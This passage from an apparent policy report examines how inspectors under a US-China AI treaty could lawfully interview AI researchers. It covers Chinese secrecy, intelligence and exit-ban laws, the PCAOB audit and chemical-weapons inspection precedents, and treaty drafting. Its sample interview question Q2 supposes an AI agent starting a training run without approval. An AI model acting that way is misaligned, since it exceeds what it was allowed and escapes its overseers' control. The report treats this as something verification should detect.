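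Critics of Chinese technology companies often cite Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law. The article also requires them to keep secret whatever they know about that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this support.

Article 7 does not forbid a treaty interview. It does not mention foreigners or technology, and the only secrets it requires people to keep are about intelligence work. B could answer all four questions without breaking it, unless an answer revealed an intelligence operation.

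But Article 7 gives the state a way to influence the interview in secret. An intelligence officer could ask B to leave out a project, or to say that a manager ordered a run when an official had ordered it. The request would probably be a secret of intelligence work, so B could not lawfully tell the inspectors about it. Leaking a state secret about intelligence work can bring up to 15 days' detention under the same law, or criminal prosecution. Obstructing intelligence officers carries similar penalties.

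Lawyers disagree about how much help B would have to give. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued in an opinion for the telecoms company Huawei that the duty to assist has limits. Article 7 requires help only "in accordance with the law", and Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. By this reasoning, an officer could not order B to do something illegal. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that such limits mean little if nobody can enforce them against the security agencies in court.

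Clarke's point seems stronger in China. If a security officer asked an engineer to mislead inspectors, the engineer would have no safe way to find out whether the request was legal. Even if China had made it a crime to lie to treaty inspectors, the engineer would have to trust that prosecutors would side with the treaty. The United States also has secret orders, such as national security letters, which can require companies to hand over records and keep quiet about it, but American companies have challenged these orders in court, sometimes successfully.

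The table compares the rules for someone in B's position.

| Law | Who can permit the answer | Whether it covers a treaty interview |
|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law | The responsible central or provincial authorities | Yes, if the answer contains a state secret |
| Counter-Espionage Law | No approver named, but legal authority to answer should be enough | Yes, if the answer is unauthorised and concerns national security |
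| Data Security Law, Article 36 | The competent Chinese authorities | Probably, if B gives stored data to a foreign enforcement agency |
| Criminal Judicial Assistance Law, Article 4 | The competent Chinese authorities | Only if the answer is for a criminal case |
| Export Control Law | The commerce ministry, for controlled technology | Only for controlled technology or sensitive information about export controls |
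| National Intelligence Law, Article 7 | No general procedure | Does not ban it, but officials can secretly direct the answers |

### Travel limits on AI staff

Holding the interview in Geneva or Singapore would not free B from these laws, and B might not be able to go. Under Article 45 of the State Secrets Law, staff who handle state secrets need approval to travel abroad. Officials must refuse approval if the trip would endanger national security or seriously harm national interests. Travel restrictions continue for a set period after these employees leave the job. The State Council's regulation also requires them to report on their time abroad, which could include what the inspectors asked.

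In 2026 the government reportedly extended similar controls to private AI companies. Bloomberg reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed prior approval to go abroad, according to 吳 (2026), *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. China had long placed such limits on nuclear scientists, key university researchers and executives of state companies.

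On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the rule now also required the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to get approval even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Bloomberg's sources, who were anonymous, expected the list of restricted people to grow. It is unclear how many families are affected.

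The government has published part of the legal basis. New exit and entry rules, in effect since 15 September, allow exit bans on people deemed to endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Officials could already stop citizens from leaving on general national security grounds, but the new wording makes it easier to do this to an AI engineer who has never handled a state secret.

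These limits would undermine some of the protections that treaty drafters have proposed. The MIRI draft offers asylum to whistleblowers, but an engineer has to leave China to use it. An engineer who got permission to travel might still speak very carefully while a spouse and children remained in China.

### The Manus founders

The Manus case shows how these powers can work together. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy Manus, which had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities said they would review the deal because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune (2026).

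In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two Singapore-based founders of Manus, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Techweez reported that they could still travel within China.

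In April, the agency banned the deal in a one-line statement that cited Chinese laws and regulations but gave no reasons, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported. In August, Manus said it would operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

The case was about a takeover, so it does not show how China would treat someone who spoke to inspectors under a treaty China had signed. The agency did not publicly accuse the founders of revealing state secrets, but officials did not need a secrecy charge to keep them in the country. Fortune notes that China routinely bars people from leaving when it may investigate them. An engineer who had given an unwelcome interview abroad would have good reason to fear an exit ban on returning home.

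### Engineer B's answers

If B's lab has no state clients and gives written permission, B could probably describe the year's projects in general terms (Q1). If one project is classified, even its name could be a state secret.

A truthful "no" to Q2 is fairly safe, provided B doesn't use confidential logs to prove it. A truthful "yes" is much more dangerous because it would embarrass the government, and officials might classify it for that reason.

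B needs the lab's permission to explain how the training method works (Q3). If the method is a state secret or a controlled technology, B also needs approval from the authorities responsible for secrecy or exports.

The risk of answering Q4 depends on who gave the order. Naming a manager is mostly a matter for the employer, but naming a government official could reveal a work secret, a state secret or an intelligence operation, and B might not know which.

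A single written authorisation from the Chinese government could cover all four answers. It would protect B much better than the treaty text alone, especially if it also barred officials from classifying the answers afterwards. But it would not stop an intelligence officer from telling B what to say, so inspectors would still have to compare the answers with run logs, chip records and interviews with B's colleagues.

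### Chinese nationals at American labs

Some of these laws do not apply to Engineer A, a Chinese national in California. Article 36 of the Data Security Law concerns data stored in China, and Article 4 of the Criminal Judicial Assistance Law binds people and organisations there. A method that Engineer A developed at an American lab is not normally a Chinese state secret.

Other Chinese laws still apply to A abroad. China's Criminal Law covers crimes that citizens commit overseas, although prosecutors may ignore offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less. If A once worked on a secret project in China, A must still protect that information after the job and any travel restrictions end. Q1 covers only work since January, so it would cause a problem mainly if A had changed jobs this year.

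The Export Control Law could apply more broadly, because read literally it covers any Chinese citizen who gives a controlled technology to a foreign organisation, even if the citizen developed it abroad. If China put a common training method on its control list, that reading would make A's ordinary work in California an offence. China would probably not enforce the law so broadly, but A could not be certain.

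Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law also applies to "citizens" and does not limit the term to those in China. A Chinese officer could ask A to hide something from inspectors, or to tell Chinese inspectors more than the lab had authorised. Agreeing could be a crime in the United States, where a person who acts under a foreign government's direction generally has to notify the Attorney General first or face up to ten years in prison. If A also revealed trade secrets, the economic espionage law could apply.

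China cannot easily arrest A in California, but it could act when A went home to visit family. The September 2026 exit rules also penalise misconduct overseas, according to The News International's *China tightens exit restrictions for citizens to safeguard national technology security* (2026). A could therefore answer an inspector's questions lawfully in California and later be barred from leaving China after a visit. The Fifth Amendment would not let A refuse to answer for fear of this.

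A green card would remove the American deemed-export problem, but A would remain a Chinese citizen. Becoming an American citizen would normally end A's Chinese nationality, because China does not recognise dual nationality. A would then be free from duties that bind only Chinese citizens, but could still face some risk when visiting China. Xue Feng was already an American citizen when the Beijing court convicted him.

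## When China has let foreign inspectors question people

Chinese secrecy law mostly forbids disclosures that officials have not approved, and officials have approved disclosures to foreign inspectors in two fields. American regulators question the staff of Chinese audit firms, and OPCW inspectors visit Chinese chemical plants under a treaty that lets them question employees. The audit case is better evidence of what changes China's position, because China refused for more than a decade before agreeing.

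### Why China kept American audit inspectors out

A company whose shares trade on a US exchange needs an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002 to oversee auditors. The PCAOB has to inspect these auditors, including those abroad. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers (the auditor's record of what it checked) and question the people who did the work.

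China would not allow this, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty and state secrets, according to WilmerHale's *PCAOB and China Reach Agreement on Sharing Information*. Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities* (2022) describes the rules behind the refusal. From 2009, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) required foreign regulators to get approval for any on-site inspection, and Chinese regulators had to lead the inspection or supply the results. The Securities Law, as revised in 2019, bars foreign regulators from investigating directly in China and bars anyone from giving them securities documents without official consent.

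Auditors were in much the same position as Engineer B. In 2011 the SEC demanded that Deloitte's Shanghai firm hand over its papers on Longtop, a software company accused of fraud. The firm replied that its staff could go to prison in China if it complied. In 2014 an SEC judge ordered the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks suspended for six months over similar refusals. They settled the following year for $500,000 each.

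The PCAOB and the CSRC tried a pilot inspection of one mainland firm under a 2016 agreement. Winston & Strawn report that the PCAOB could not finish it because Chinese authorities withheld or redacted papers that they said contained sensitive information or state secrets. In May 2020, according to Xinhua, the CSRC cited its help with the pilot as evidence of cooperation and said it had repeatedly proposed joint inspections since 2019. By that August it had sent the Americans a fourth version of its proposal, according to China's State Council.

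Even before 2022, the dispute was largely about who controlled the inspection, and China was not claiming that its law ruled out foreign inspectors altogether. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) quotes the PCAOB's complaint that Chinese authorities insisted on having a cooperation agreement first and on reviewing audit papers before the inspectors saw them. The PCAOB had faced similar legal requirements in other countries and had signed agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities, but it could not get an agreement that China would finalise and then carry out.

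### The threat of delisting

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became US law in December 2020. It required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government's position stopped the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row.

The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. The finding affected 15 accounting firms whose clients included more than 160 public companies together worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022). Two more such findings would have led to trading bans in 2024.

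China signed an agreement in August 2022. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said access was "only possible because of the leverage" the Act had created (PCAOB, 2022). The timing supports her claim, though she had an obvious reason to flatter Congress. China had offered joint inspections before the Act passed, so the Act's threat probably changed the terms China would accept more than its willingness to admit inspectors at all.

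China could also limit its concession by withdrawing companies from American exchanges. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Winston & Strawn read this as a sign that Beijing would put national security ahead of the benefits of an American listing. An AI treaty would face a similar risk if a government could move its most sensitive research to an institution the treaty did not cover.

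### What the two governments agreed

The agreement is called the Statement of Protocol, and neither government has published the text. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the signing, the agreement let the PCAOB choose, without Chinese input, which firms, audits and suspected violations to examine, see complete working papers and keep what it needed. It also gave the PCAOB "direct access to interview and take testimony from all personnel" connected with those audits.

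Inspectors interview audit staff during a regular inspection to learn how they did their work, while investigators take testimony when they suspect a violation. If an auditor refuses to cooperate, American law lets the PCAOB bar them from working on the audits of US-listed companies, so both the interviews and the testimony were compelled by the standard used for treaty interviews.

The CSRC described the same agreement differently. An official quoted in CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022) said that the two sides would coordinate inspection plans in advance, that the Americans must get documents through the Chinese regulator, and that questioning would take place with Chinese "participation and assistance". The official also said the agreement rested on equivalence, meaning each side's regulators could inspect firms in the other country.

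Winston & Strawn thought the differences between the PCAOB's and the CSRC's accounts might obstruct the agreement in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* suggested that China might still resist inspections of certain firms. But both accounts can be accurate, because the PCAOB could choose a witness without consulting anyone, and the CSRC could then bring the witness to the interview and have an official attend.

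Under the compromise on secrets, China could not withhold or redact audit papers for any reason, but inspectors would see personal information and other restricted data under "view only" procedures, according to Davis Polk. Investigators could question witnesses directly and make their own transcripts.

### What inspectors did in Hong Kong

The PCAOB tested the agreement that autumn. Its *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the results says more than 30 staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks, from September to November. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. Williams said the team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than usual.

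The inspectors deliberately asked for the kinds of audit that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned enterprises. They began with five audits and added three as they learned more about the firms' work, including one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. They read thousands of unredacted pages and took away the copies they asked for.

Separately, PCAOB staff gave the CSRC a list of witnesses on 22 August, four days before the two sides signed. The CSRC arranged for the witnesses to testify on the PCAOB's schedule, and the planned testimony ended on 11 November. The PCAOB says China also arranged every interview the inspectors requested. The PCAOB did not publish how many people it questioned.

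On 15 December the PCAOB concluded that it had been able to inspect and investigate completely, and withdrew its 2021 findings. SEC chair Gary Gensler was more guarded, writing that the test had succeeded "at least in 2022", according to CCH (2022).

No outsider checked that conclusion, and both governments wanted to avoid mass delistings. Still, there is some evidence that the inspections were real. In May 2023, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, which suggests that Chinese officials had not thoroughly cleaned up the papers first. That November, the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million in total after staff shared answers to internal training tests.

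The interviews are harder to judge because neither regulator has described what Chinese officials did while the Americans asked questions. An auditor explaining a revenue estimate may not mind an official listening, but a witness who knows that a ministry pressed a client to hide a loss probably would.

### How China changed its rules afterwards

In February 2023 the CSRC and three other bodies, including the secrecy bureau, replaced the 2009 rules. The new rules, in force since 31 March 2023, no longer require Chinese regulators to lead on-site inspections or supply the results. Foreign regulators must instead work through a cross-border cooperation arrangement, and a Chinese firm still needs official consent before it cooperates with them or gives them documents.

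Under the 2023 rules, much of the screening also happens before the inspection. A company needs approval before it gives its auditor anything containing state secrets or the work secrets of government bodies. If the company complies, the audit papers should contain few secrets by the time an American inspector opens them. According to Winston & Strawn, the CSRC had already said in 2022 that audit papers generally do not contain state secrets. Only a few years earlier, Chinese authorities had withheld audit papers on the ground that they might contain such secrets.

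China did not have to loosen its main secrecy statutes to let foreign inspectors question people. American inspections continued even after the 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law. This is strong evidence that official permission is the decisive factor, and that a strict statute does not prevent officials from giving it.

### Where the audit agreement stands in 2026

The agreement has survived, although US officials trust it less. In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that the PCAOB's new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026).

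In October the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, watching his inspectors work in Shanghai and meeting the CSRC's chairman in Beijing (China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). He was the first head of the PCAOB to visit the mainland since the agreement took effect. The American side repeated that it would not lower its standards for inspections in China, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

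The threat behind the agreement remains. In December 2022 Congress cut the period before a trading ban from three years to two, and the PCAOB can make a new finding whenever China obstructs it. But the PCAOB has become less active. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 auditing cases that the PCAOB completed in 2025 before Williams left in July, and five under her acting successor. These figures cover all countries, so they do not show that China has become less cooperative.

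### Chemical weapons inspections in China

China has admitted OPCW inspectors since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. They have carried out several hundred inspections of chemical plants and of the chemical weapons that Japan's army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

China's domestic legal basis for these inspections is a 1995 State Council regulation on controlled chemicals. Companies that make, sell or use these chemicals must report their data and purposes to the authorities and accept official supervision. They owe these duties to Chinese officials, who can bring OPCW inspectors with them. Unlike the 1998 American statute, the regulation has no procedure for dealing with an owner who refuses consent. It also has no rule on questioning staff, so the terms of an interview come mainly from the Convention.

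The 1991 draft that Stockton examined gave inspectors the right to interview staff and the inspected state the right to object to questions, and the Convention's Verification Annex keeps both. The state's representatives attend the interview. If they object to a question and the lead inspector insists on it, the team puts the question in writing and the state replies. To protect secrets, the state may also identify equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, as long as it still demonstrates that it is complying.

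This gives the government considerable control over what an employee says. A Chinese official hears every question, can object to it, and might answer it in the employee's place. That is usually tolerable in a chemical inspection, because inspectors rely mainly on physical evidence and company records.

The record also consists of routine visits and visits to abandoned weapons. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection anywhere, so nobody knows how China would respond to one. China has bad memories of a similar episode in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. China eventually agreed to a search in a Saudi port with American experts present, which found nothing. Chinese officials would probably remember the *Yinhe* if the United States asked to question Engineer B based on secret intelligence.

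### What made access possible

The two cases have much in common, but they differ on how much it would have cost China to refuse.

| Condition | Audit firms | Chemical plants | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State approval in advance | The 2022 agreement, plus official consent for firms to cooperate | Ratification of the Convention and a domestic regulation | China could give it in the same way |
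| A Chinese official present | The CSRC takes part in questioning | The Convention provides for it | Likely, but a problem for questions about officials |
| Protection for secrets | Companies screen what auditors receive; some data is view-only | The state can set aside sensitive items unrelated to compliance | Difficult, because the research is what inspectors ask about |
| Cost of refusing | Trading bans on more than 160 companies | A report of non-cooperation and possible treaty measures | Nothing comparable so far |

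A large, automatic penalty is not always needed to get China to accept inspections. China joined the chemical weapons treaty at the start, on the same terms as nearly every other country, and the inspections threatened little that it valued. The penalty mattered for audit inspections because China had spent years refusing them. AI looks more like the audit case, because China treats the technology as strategic and one of the inspecting governments would be its main rival.

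### How far the precedents apply to AI

Audit papers are easier to show to foreign inspectors than a lab's research, because a company can keep a secret weapons contract out of its auditor's files and still get its accounts audited. A lab can't keep its training methods from the engineers inspectors would question, since they need to know those methods to do their jobs. The closest it could come would be to keep a separate record of each large training run, showing who approved it and when but leaving out the technical details. Inspectors could then question staff mainly about that record.

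China's handling of research laboratories is less encouraging. In early 2021 a team convened by the World Health Organization went to Wuhan to study the origins of COVID-19. Its members worked alongside a Chinese team of equal size and met scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during a visit of a few hours. But they did not get the raw data they requested on the earliest known patients, and that July China rejected a plan for further work that included audits of laboratories. The team had no treaty right to inspect anything, and China faced no automatic penalty for refusing. Answers to the team's questions could also have embarrassed the government, as answers to Q2 and Q4 might.

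Chinese AI companies have recently been wary of American officials even when no inspection was involved. In July 2026 a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited three Chinese cities and failed to get meetings with some leading technology companies. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reported that observers saw the refusals as a sign of new caution about AI. 王 (2026), in *The Uninvited Inspectors*, a harsher article in a Chinese outlet, pointed out that the commission had called for tighter export controls the year before. The episode is weak evidence of what China would do under a treaty it had signed, but it does suggest that no company will volunteer its engineers before Beijing approves.

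It is also unclear what could replace the threat of delisting. Alibaba and Baidu shares trade in the United States, but DeepSeek and Moonshot shares do not, so a trading ban would not affect some of the most important labs. The United States could make access to advanced chips depend on access to researchers. But it already restricts many chip sales to China, so it would have to offer more chips as well as threaten to withhold them, and those chips could support the research that the treaty was meant to limit. Each state could also suspend interviews at home if the other blocked them, but this would put real pressure only on a government that wanted the interviews.

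If an AI treaty copied the audit agreement, the inspectors would put Engineer B on a list and a Chinese agency would arrange the interview. B could describe the year's projects (Q1) with an official listening and some assurance that the answers were lawful. The inspectors could view the run logs before asking whether an AI agent had started a run without approval (Q2), so a false "no" would be risky. China would probably offer view-only access to documents about the training method (Q3), or object to the question. B's answer to Q4 would be the least useful, because if an official had ordered the run, B would have to say so in front of another official.

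## Writing the treaty and the statute so that interviews are lawful

The treaty text has to settle five questions: who sits in the interview room, who asks the questions, what they may ask, what a refusal means, and whether a state may limit an interview on constitutional grounds. National legislation comes afterwards, because Congress and the Chinese authorities can only authorise an interview if they know its terms.

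### Who asks the questions

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex, Part X* bars nationals of the accusing state and the inspected state from the team that carries out a chemical challenge inspection. The accusing state can send an observer if the inspected state agrees. The observer may advise the team and contact their embassy throughout the inspection, but gets only the site access that the inspected state grants.

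An AI treaty could use this arrangement instead of having American and Chinese officials ask the questions, as Scher and colleagues propose. Inspectors from third countries would conduct the interview, and an American or Chinese observer could listen to most of it. The observer should leave for Q3, on how the training method works, because otherwise the engineer would be explaining the method directly to a rival government. The drawback is that the government with the most at stake would have to trust someone else's judgement of the technical answer.

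States should also vet inspectors early. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general verification rules (*Verification Annex, Part II*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), a state has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector and cannot remove anyone from a team after receiving notice of an inspection. A similar rule would let the United States check each inspector's nationality and employer against its export controls before anyone scheduled an interview. A state could abuse the rule by rejecting every competent candidate, so the treaty body needs a way to challenge repeated rejections.

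### What inspectors may ask

Chemical inspectors may request only information they need for the inspection, and the inspected state can object to a question after they ask it. That works for factual questions about a plant, but an AI engineer would not know beforehand which answers were lawful.

A better approach is to list standard questions in an annex to the treaty, so that both governments can authorise the answers in advance. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* confirms that the chemical treaty's annexes bind states as firmly as its articles. That treaty has a quick procedure for technical changes to its annexes, but states cannot use it to change Part X. An AI treaty could likewise allow quick updates to the questions but not to the constitutional protections.

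A lab that sees the questions beforehand can rehearse its answers, so inspectors should be free to ask follow-up questions when an answer conflicts with a record or a colleague's account. The advance authorisations would have to cover those follow-ups too.

### Who sits in

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview, much as the host state's officials attend interviews during chemical inspections. An official in the room can stop an inspector from probing for secrets, but can also frighten the researcher.

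Barring government officials from interviews might not help much. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people without Iraqi officials present. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported in March 2003 that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Someone who expects the government to ask about the conversation afterwards may want a witness.

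The most workable rule is probably to let the engineer choose a lawyer to attend the interview, along with one host official who may object to a question but may not answer it. The engineer's managers should not attend. For Q4, on who ordered the run, inspectors should rely first on the lab's approval records, because neither engineer will find it easy to accuse a superior in front of an official.

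### What a refusal means

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may note in their report any refusal to allow an interview or an answer, along with the explanation given. A challenge inspection report must also assess how far the state cooperated. If cooperation falls short, the head of the OPCW asks the state for clarification and, if doubts remain, informs the Executive Council, the organization's governing committee. A refusal is therefore a reason for further inquiry but does not by itself prove a violation.

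A refusal to answer is stronger evidence of a violation when witnesses at innocent labs rarely refuse. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a lab broke the rules. If 80% of witnesses at guilty labs refuse to answer Q2, and 40% of witnesses at innocent labs refuse on their lawyers' advice, a refusal raises the chance of a violation only to about 18%. If the government offers immunity and the refusal rates fall to 50% and 5%, a refusal raises the chance to about 53%. These invented figures illustrate why removing legitimate reasons for silence makes the remaining refusals more informative.

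The treaty should therefore require the report to record who refused and why. An engineer's Fifth Amendment claim is little evidence against the United States, but it is much stronger evidence if the government then declines to grant immunity or hand over the logs. American law allows a comparable inference outside criminal trials. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the Supreme Court let a prison disciplinary board hold an inmate's silence against him, which a criminal jury may not do.

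Drafters also have to limit what states can do in response to a refusal. The MIRI draft allows "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, when there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The draft should state that refusing an interview is never sufficient evidence on its own. Otherwise, an engineer who refuses on a lawyer's advice could inadvertently help justify an attack.

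### The constitutional savings clause

Paragraph 41 of Part X requires a state to allow "the greatest degree of access" while taking into account its constitutional obligations on "proprietary rights or searches and seizures". A state may not use the paragraph to "conceal evasion" of the treaty's bans. Under paragraph 42, a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

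The Justice Department's 1996 assurance that a blocked search would not breach the treaty rested on paragraph 41 and did not mention paragraph 42. If the United States blocked an inspection and offered no alternative, it would probably be in breach.

An AI treaty needs a broader clause than paragraph 41, which concerns access to places and does not mention self-incrimination. The new clause should cover a witness's refusal to give incriminating answers and list the substitutes the state must then offer, such as run logs, an interview with a colleague or an immunity order.

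One objection is that either government could use the clause to escape inspection. Scher describes chemical challenge inspections as carrying no right of refusal. A state cannot refuse the whole inspection, but it can limit what inspectors see. Supporters can reply that a refusal is itself evidence and that a state which keeps invoking its constitution will look guilty, though no chemical challenge inspection has tested this. The reply is persuasive if refusals are rare and the state has to explain them, but weaker if both states refuse often, because each can then point to the other's refusals.

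Leaving out a constitutional exception would not solve the problem. Articles IX and X of the MIRI draft contain no such exception, so if American judges found no probable cause to search a private lab, the United States would break the treaty by obeying its Constitution. Countries could evade inspection more easily through the draft's voting rule. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council that includes the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's Executive Council votes to stop it. Drafters worried about evasion should change the voting rule first.

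### Why the clause would affect the two countries differently

In the United States, a judge or a witness can block part of an inspection even if the president wants it to go ahead. In China, courts are very unlikely to stop an interview that the leadership has approved. A clause modelled on paragraph 41 would therefore excuse American refusals more often than Chinese ones, and the Chinese government would probably see it as one-sided.

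A clause that covered every constitutional duty would let Chinese officials object to almost any question by citing Article 53 of China's constitution, which requires citizens to keep state secrets. The clause should instead name the protected rights and require the state to identify the legal rule behind each refusal.

No wording would affect both states equally. The fairest approach may be to judge both by whether the inspectors received enough information to resolve their suspicion. A refusal on constitutional grounds would then change how a state provides the information, but not how much it must provide.

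### The power to refuse on national security grounds

The US Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* lets the president deny chemical inspections on national security grounds, a power that goes further than the treaty the 1998 Act implements. Under Part X, a state may manage inspectors' access to protect national security, for example by covering equipment or logging off computers, but it must still provide access. A president who denied a whole inspection would be acting lawfully under the statute but would probably put the United States in breach of the treaty.

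Drafters of an AI treaty could narrow this power by allowing a head of government only to exclude a named subject, such as a weapons project, or to postpone an interview for up to ten days. The president would have to sign the decision, tell Congress within two days and offer the inspectors another source of information. The 1998 Act requires only an annual report to Congress on inspections.

The narrower rule would not stop a president from breaking the treaty to keep inspectors away, but it would make the refusal harder to present as ordinary compliance, and therefore better evidence.

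### What one American statute has to combine

Stockton insisted that the legal recommendations for chemical inspections formed "an integrated package". The recommendations for AI interviews do too, because each protection depends on others.

| Clause | What goes wrong without it | Section that explains the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative and criminal warrants, and a crime that can support the criminal ones | An owner can keep inspectors out | "How the United States admitted chemical weapons inspectors to private plants"; "Whether AI companies could be inspected on the same terms" |
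| Subpoenas for records and testimony, with treaty interviews counted as agency proceedings | A can decline every question, and no agency can grant immunity | "Making a researcher answer: subpoenas, self-incrimination and immunity" |
| Use immunity, extended to immigration cases | A can lawfully withhold Q2 and Q4, or risks a visa by answering | The same section |
| Permission for engineers to disclose secrets and for officials to pass them on | The lab can sue, and prosecutors might allege economic espionage | "Trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements" |
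| Compensation for leaks | Labs have a stronger case for stopping interviews | The same section |
| An export exception for interview answers | Parts of the answer to Q3 may be illegal exports | "Export controls on what a researcher says" |

The statute also needs a stable definition of the crime. Under Article VIII of the MIRI draft treaty, a division of the treaty body can change the definition of restricted research. If American criminal law followed those changes automatically, a researcher might not know whether an answer was incriminating, and a court might find the law too vague. Congress could require a US agency to publish each change, and could limit criminal penalties to work done after publication.

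The United States could join the treaty before it has an implementing statute, because the Senate can approve a treaty without the House. This happened with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States joined eighteen months before it had a statute. The president could avoid this gap by waiting for the statute before completing ratification, though that would give Congress longer to reopen the terms. Both houses could instead approve the agreement and its domestic rules in one statute by ordinary majorities, much as Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on strategic missiles. Senators might object to losing the two-thirds vote that treaties require.

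### What China has to approve in advance

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, concludes that workable arrangements will need engagement with the relevant public authorities. For interviews, that means several authorities, because under the laws described in "Chinese secrecy, intelligence and data laws", no single agency can approve everything B might say.

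China could handle this through a single lead agency that collects the other approvals before inspections begin:

- the secrecy authorities approve the standard questions and confirm in writing that nobody will classify the answers afterwards;
- the science ministry, or another responsible ministry, approves answers about scientific secrets;
- the commerce ministry licenses any controlled technology the answers may reveal;
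- the data authorities approve the use of run logs, in case an inspector counts as a foreign enforcement body;
- the exit and entry authorities agree not to restrict B or B's family because of the interview.

The lead agency should then issue one document to the lab, to B by name and to the treaty body. The lab needs a copy because the secrecy procedures apply to organisations. B needs a copy because a promise between governments would be hard to rely on in a police interview. The treaty body needs one so that it can protest if officials later act against B.

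An administrative document may not be enough to prevent a prosecution, because under China's Legislation Law only the national legislature and its Standing Committee can make rules on crimes and punishments. When the Standing Committee ratifies the treaty, it should also declare that truthful answers in an authorised interview are not an offence. The audit agreement in "When China has let foreign inspectors question people" worked without a published declaration like this, but auditors were less likely than AI researchers to have to discuss a government order.

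The drawback for China is that it must authorise answers before knowing what they will be. China would probably exclude military projects by name, and the treaty should require it to list those exclusions in advance.

### Whether the deadlines are long enough

A challenge inspection needs short deadlines so that nobody has time to hide evidence, but warrants and immunity orders take time to obtain. The table compares the chemical rules, including the four hours that BIS gives an American owner to consent, with the MIRI draft. The last row assumes that the government passes on the notice at once and that the AI statute copies the four-hour rule.

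| Step | Chemical challenge inspection | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the team reaches the country | At least 12 hours | None stated |
| Latest access to a declared site | Usually about 27 hours after the team reaches the country | 24 hours after the Council calls the inspection |
| Latest access to an undeclared site | 108 hours after the team reaches the country | The same 24 hours |
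| Maximum length of the inspection | 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more | None stated |
| Time left for a warrant if the owner refuses | About 35 hours for a declared site, 116 for an undeclared one | 20 hours |

Twenty hours is enough to get a warrant if the evidence is ready. Title 22 of the US Code lets federal magistrate judges issue warrants for chemical inspections, and federal judges can approve criminal warrants by telephone. Officials must normally carry out criminal searches between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., which could use up eight of the twenty hours unless the judge allows a night search. The United States would also see the evidence before the 24 hours began, because it has a seat on the Council that calls the inspection.

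Twenty hours is not enough if investigators still have to confirm a weak tip, or if the owner asks a court to stop the search. An appeal could take days or weeks. The treaty should pause the deadline while a court considers the case, as long as the state preserves the evidence. American officials can already require a cloud provider to keep existing records for 90 days without a court order, and Congress could extend that duty to labs.

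Preserving records is also safer than searching everyone who leaves. The MIRI draft lets officials inspect people and vehicles leaving a suspected site during the 24 hours, but the chemical treaty exempts people and their private cars from this inspection. Searching every employee without suspicion would invite a Fourth Amendment challenge, and even a thorough search might miss a small storage drive.

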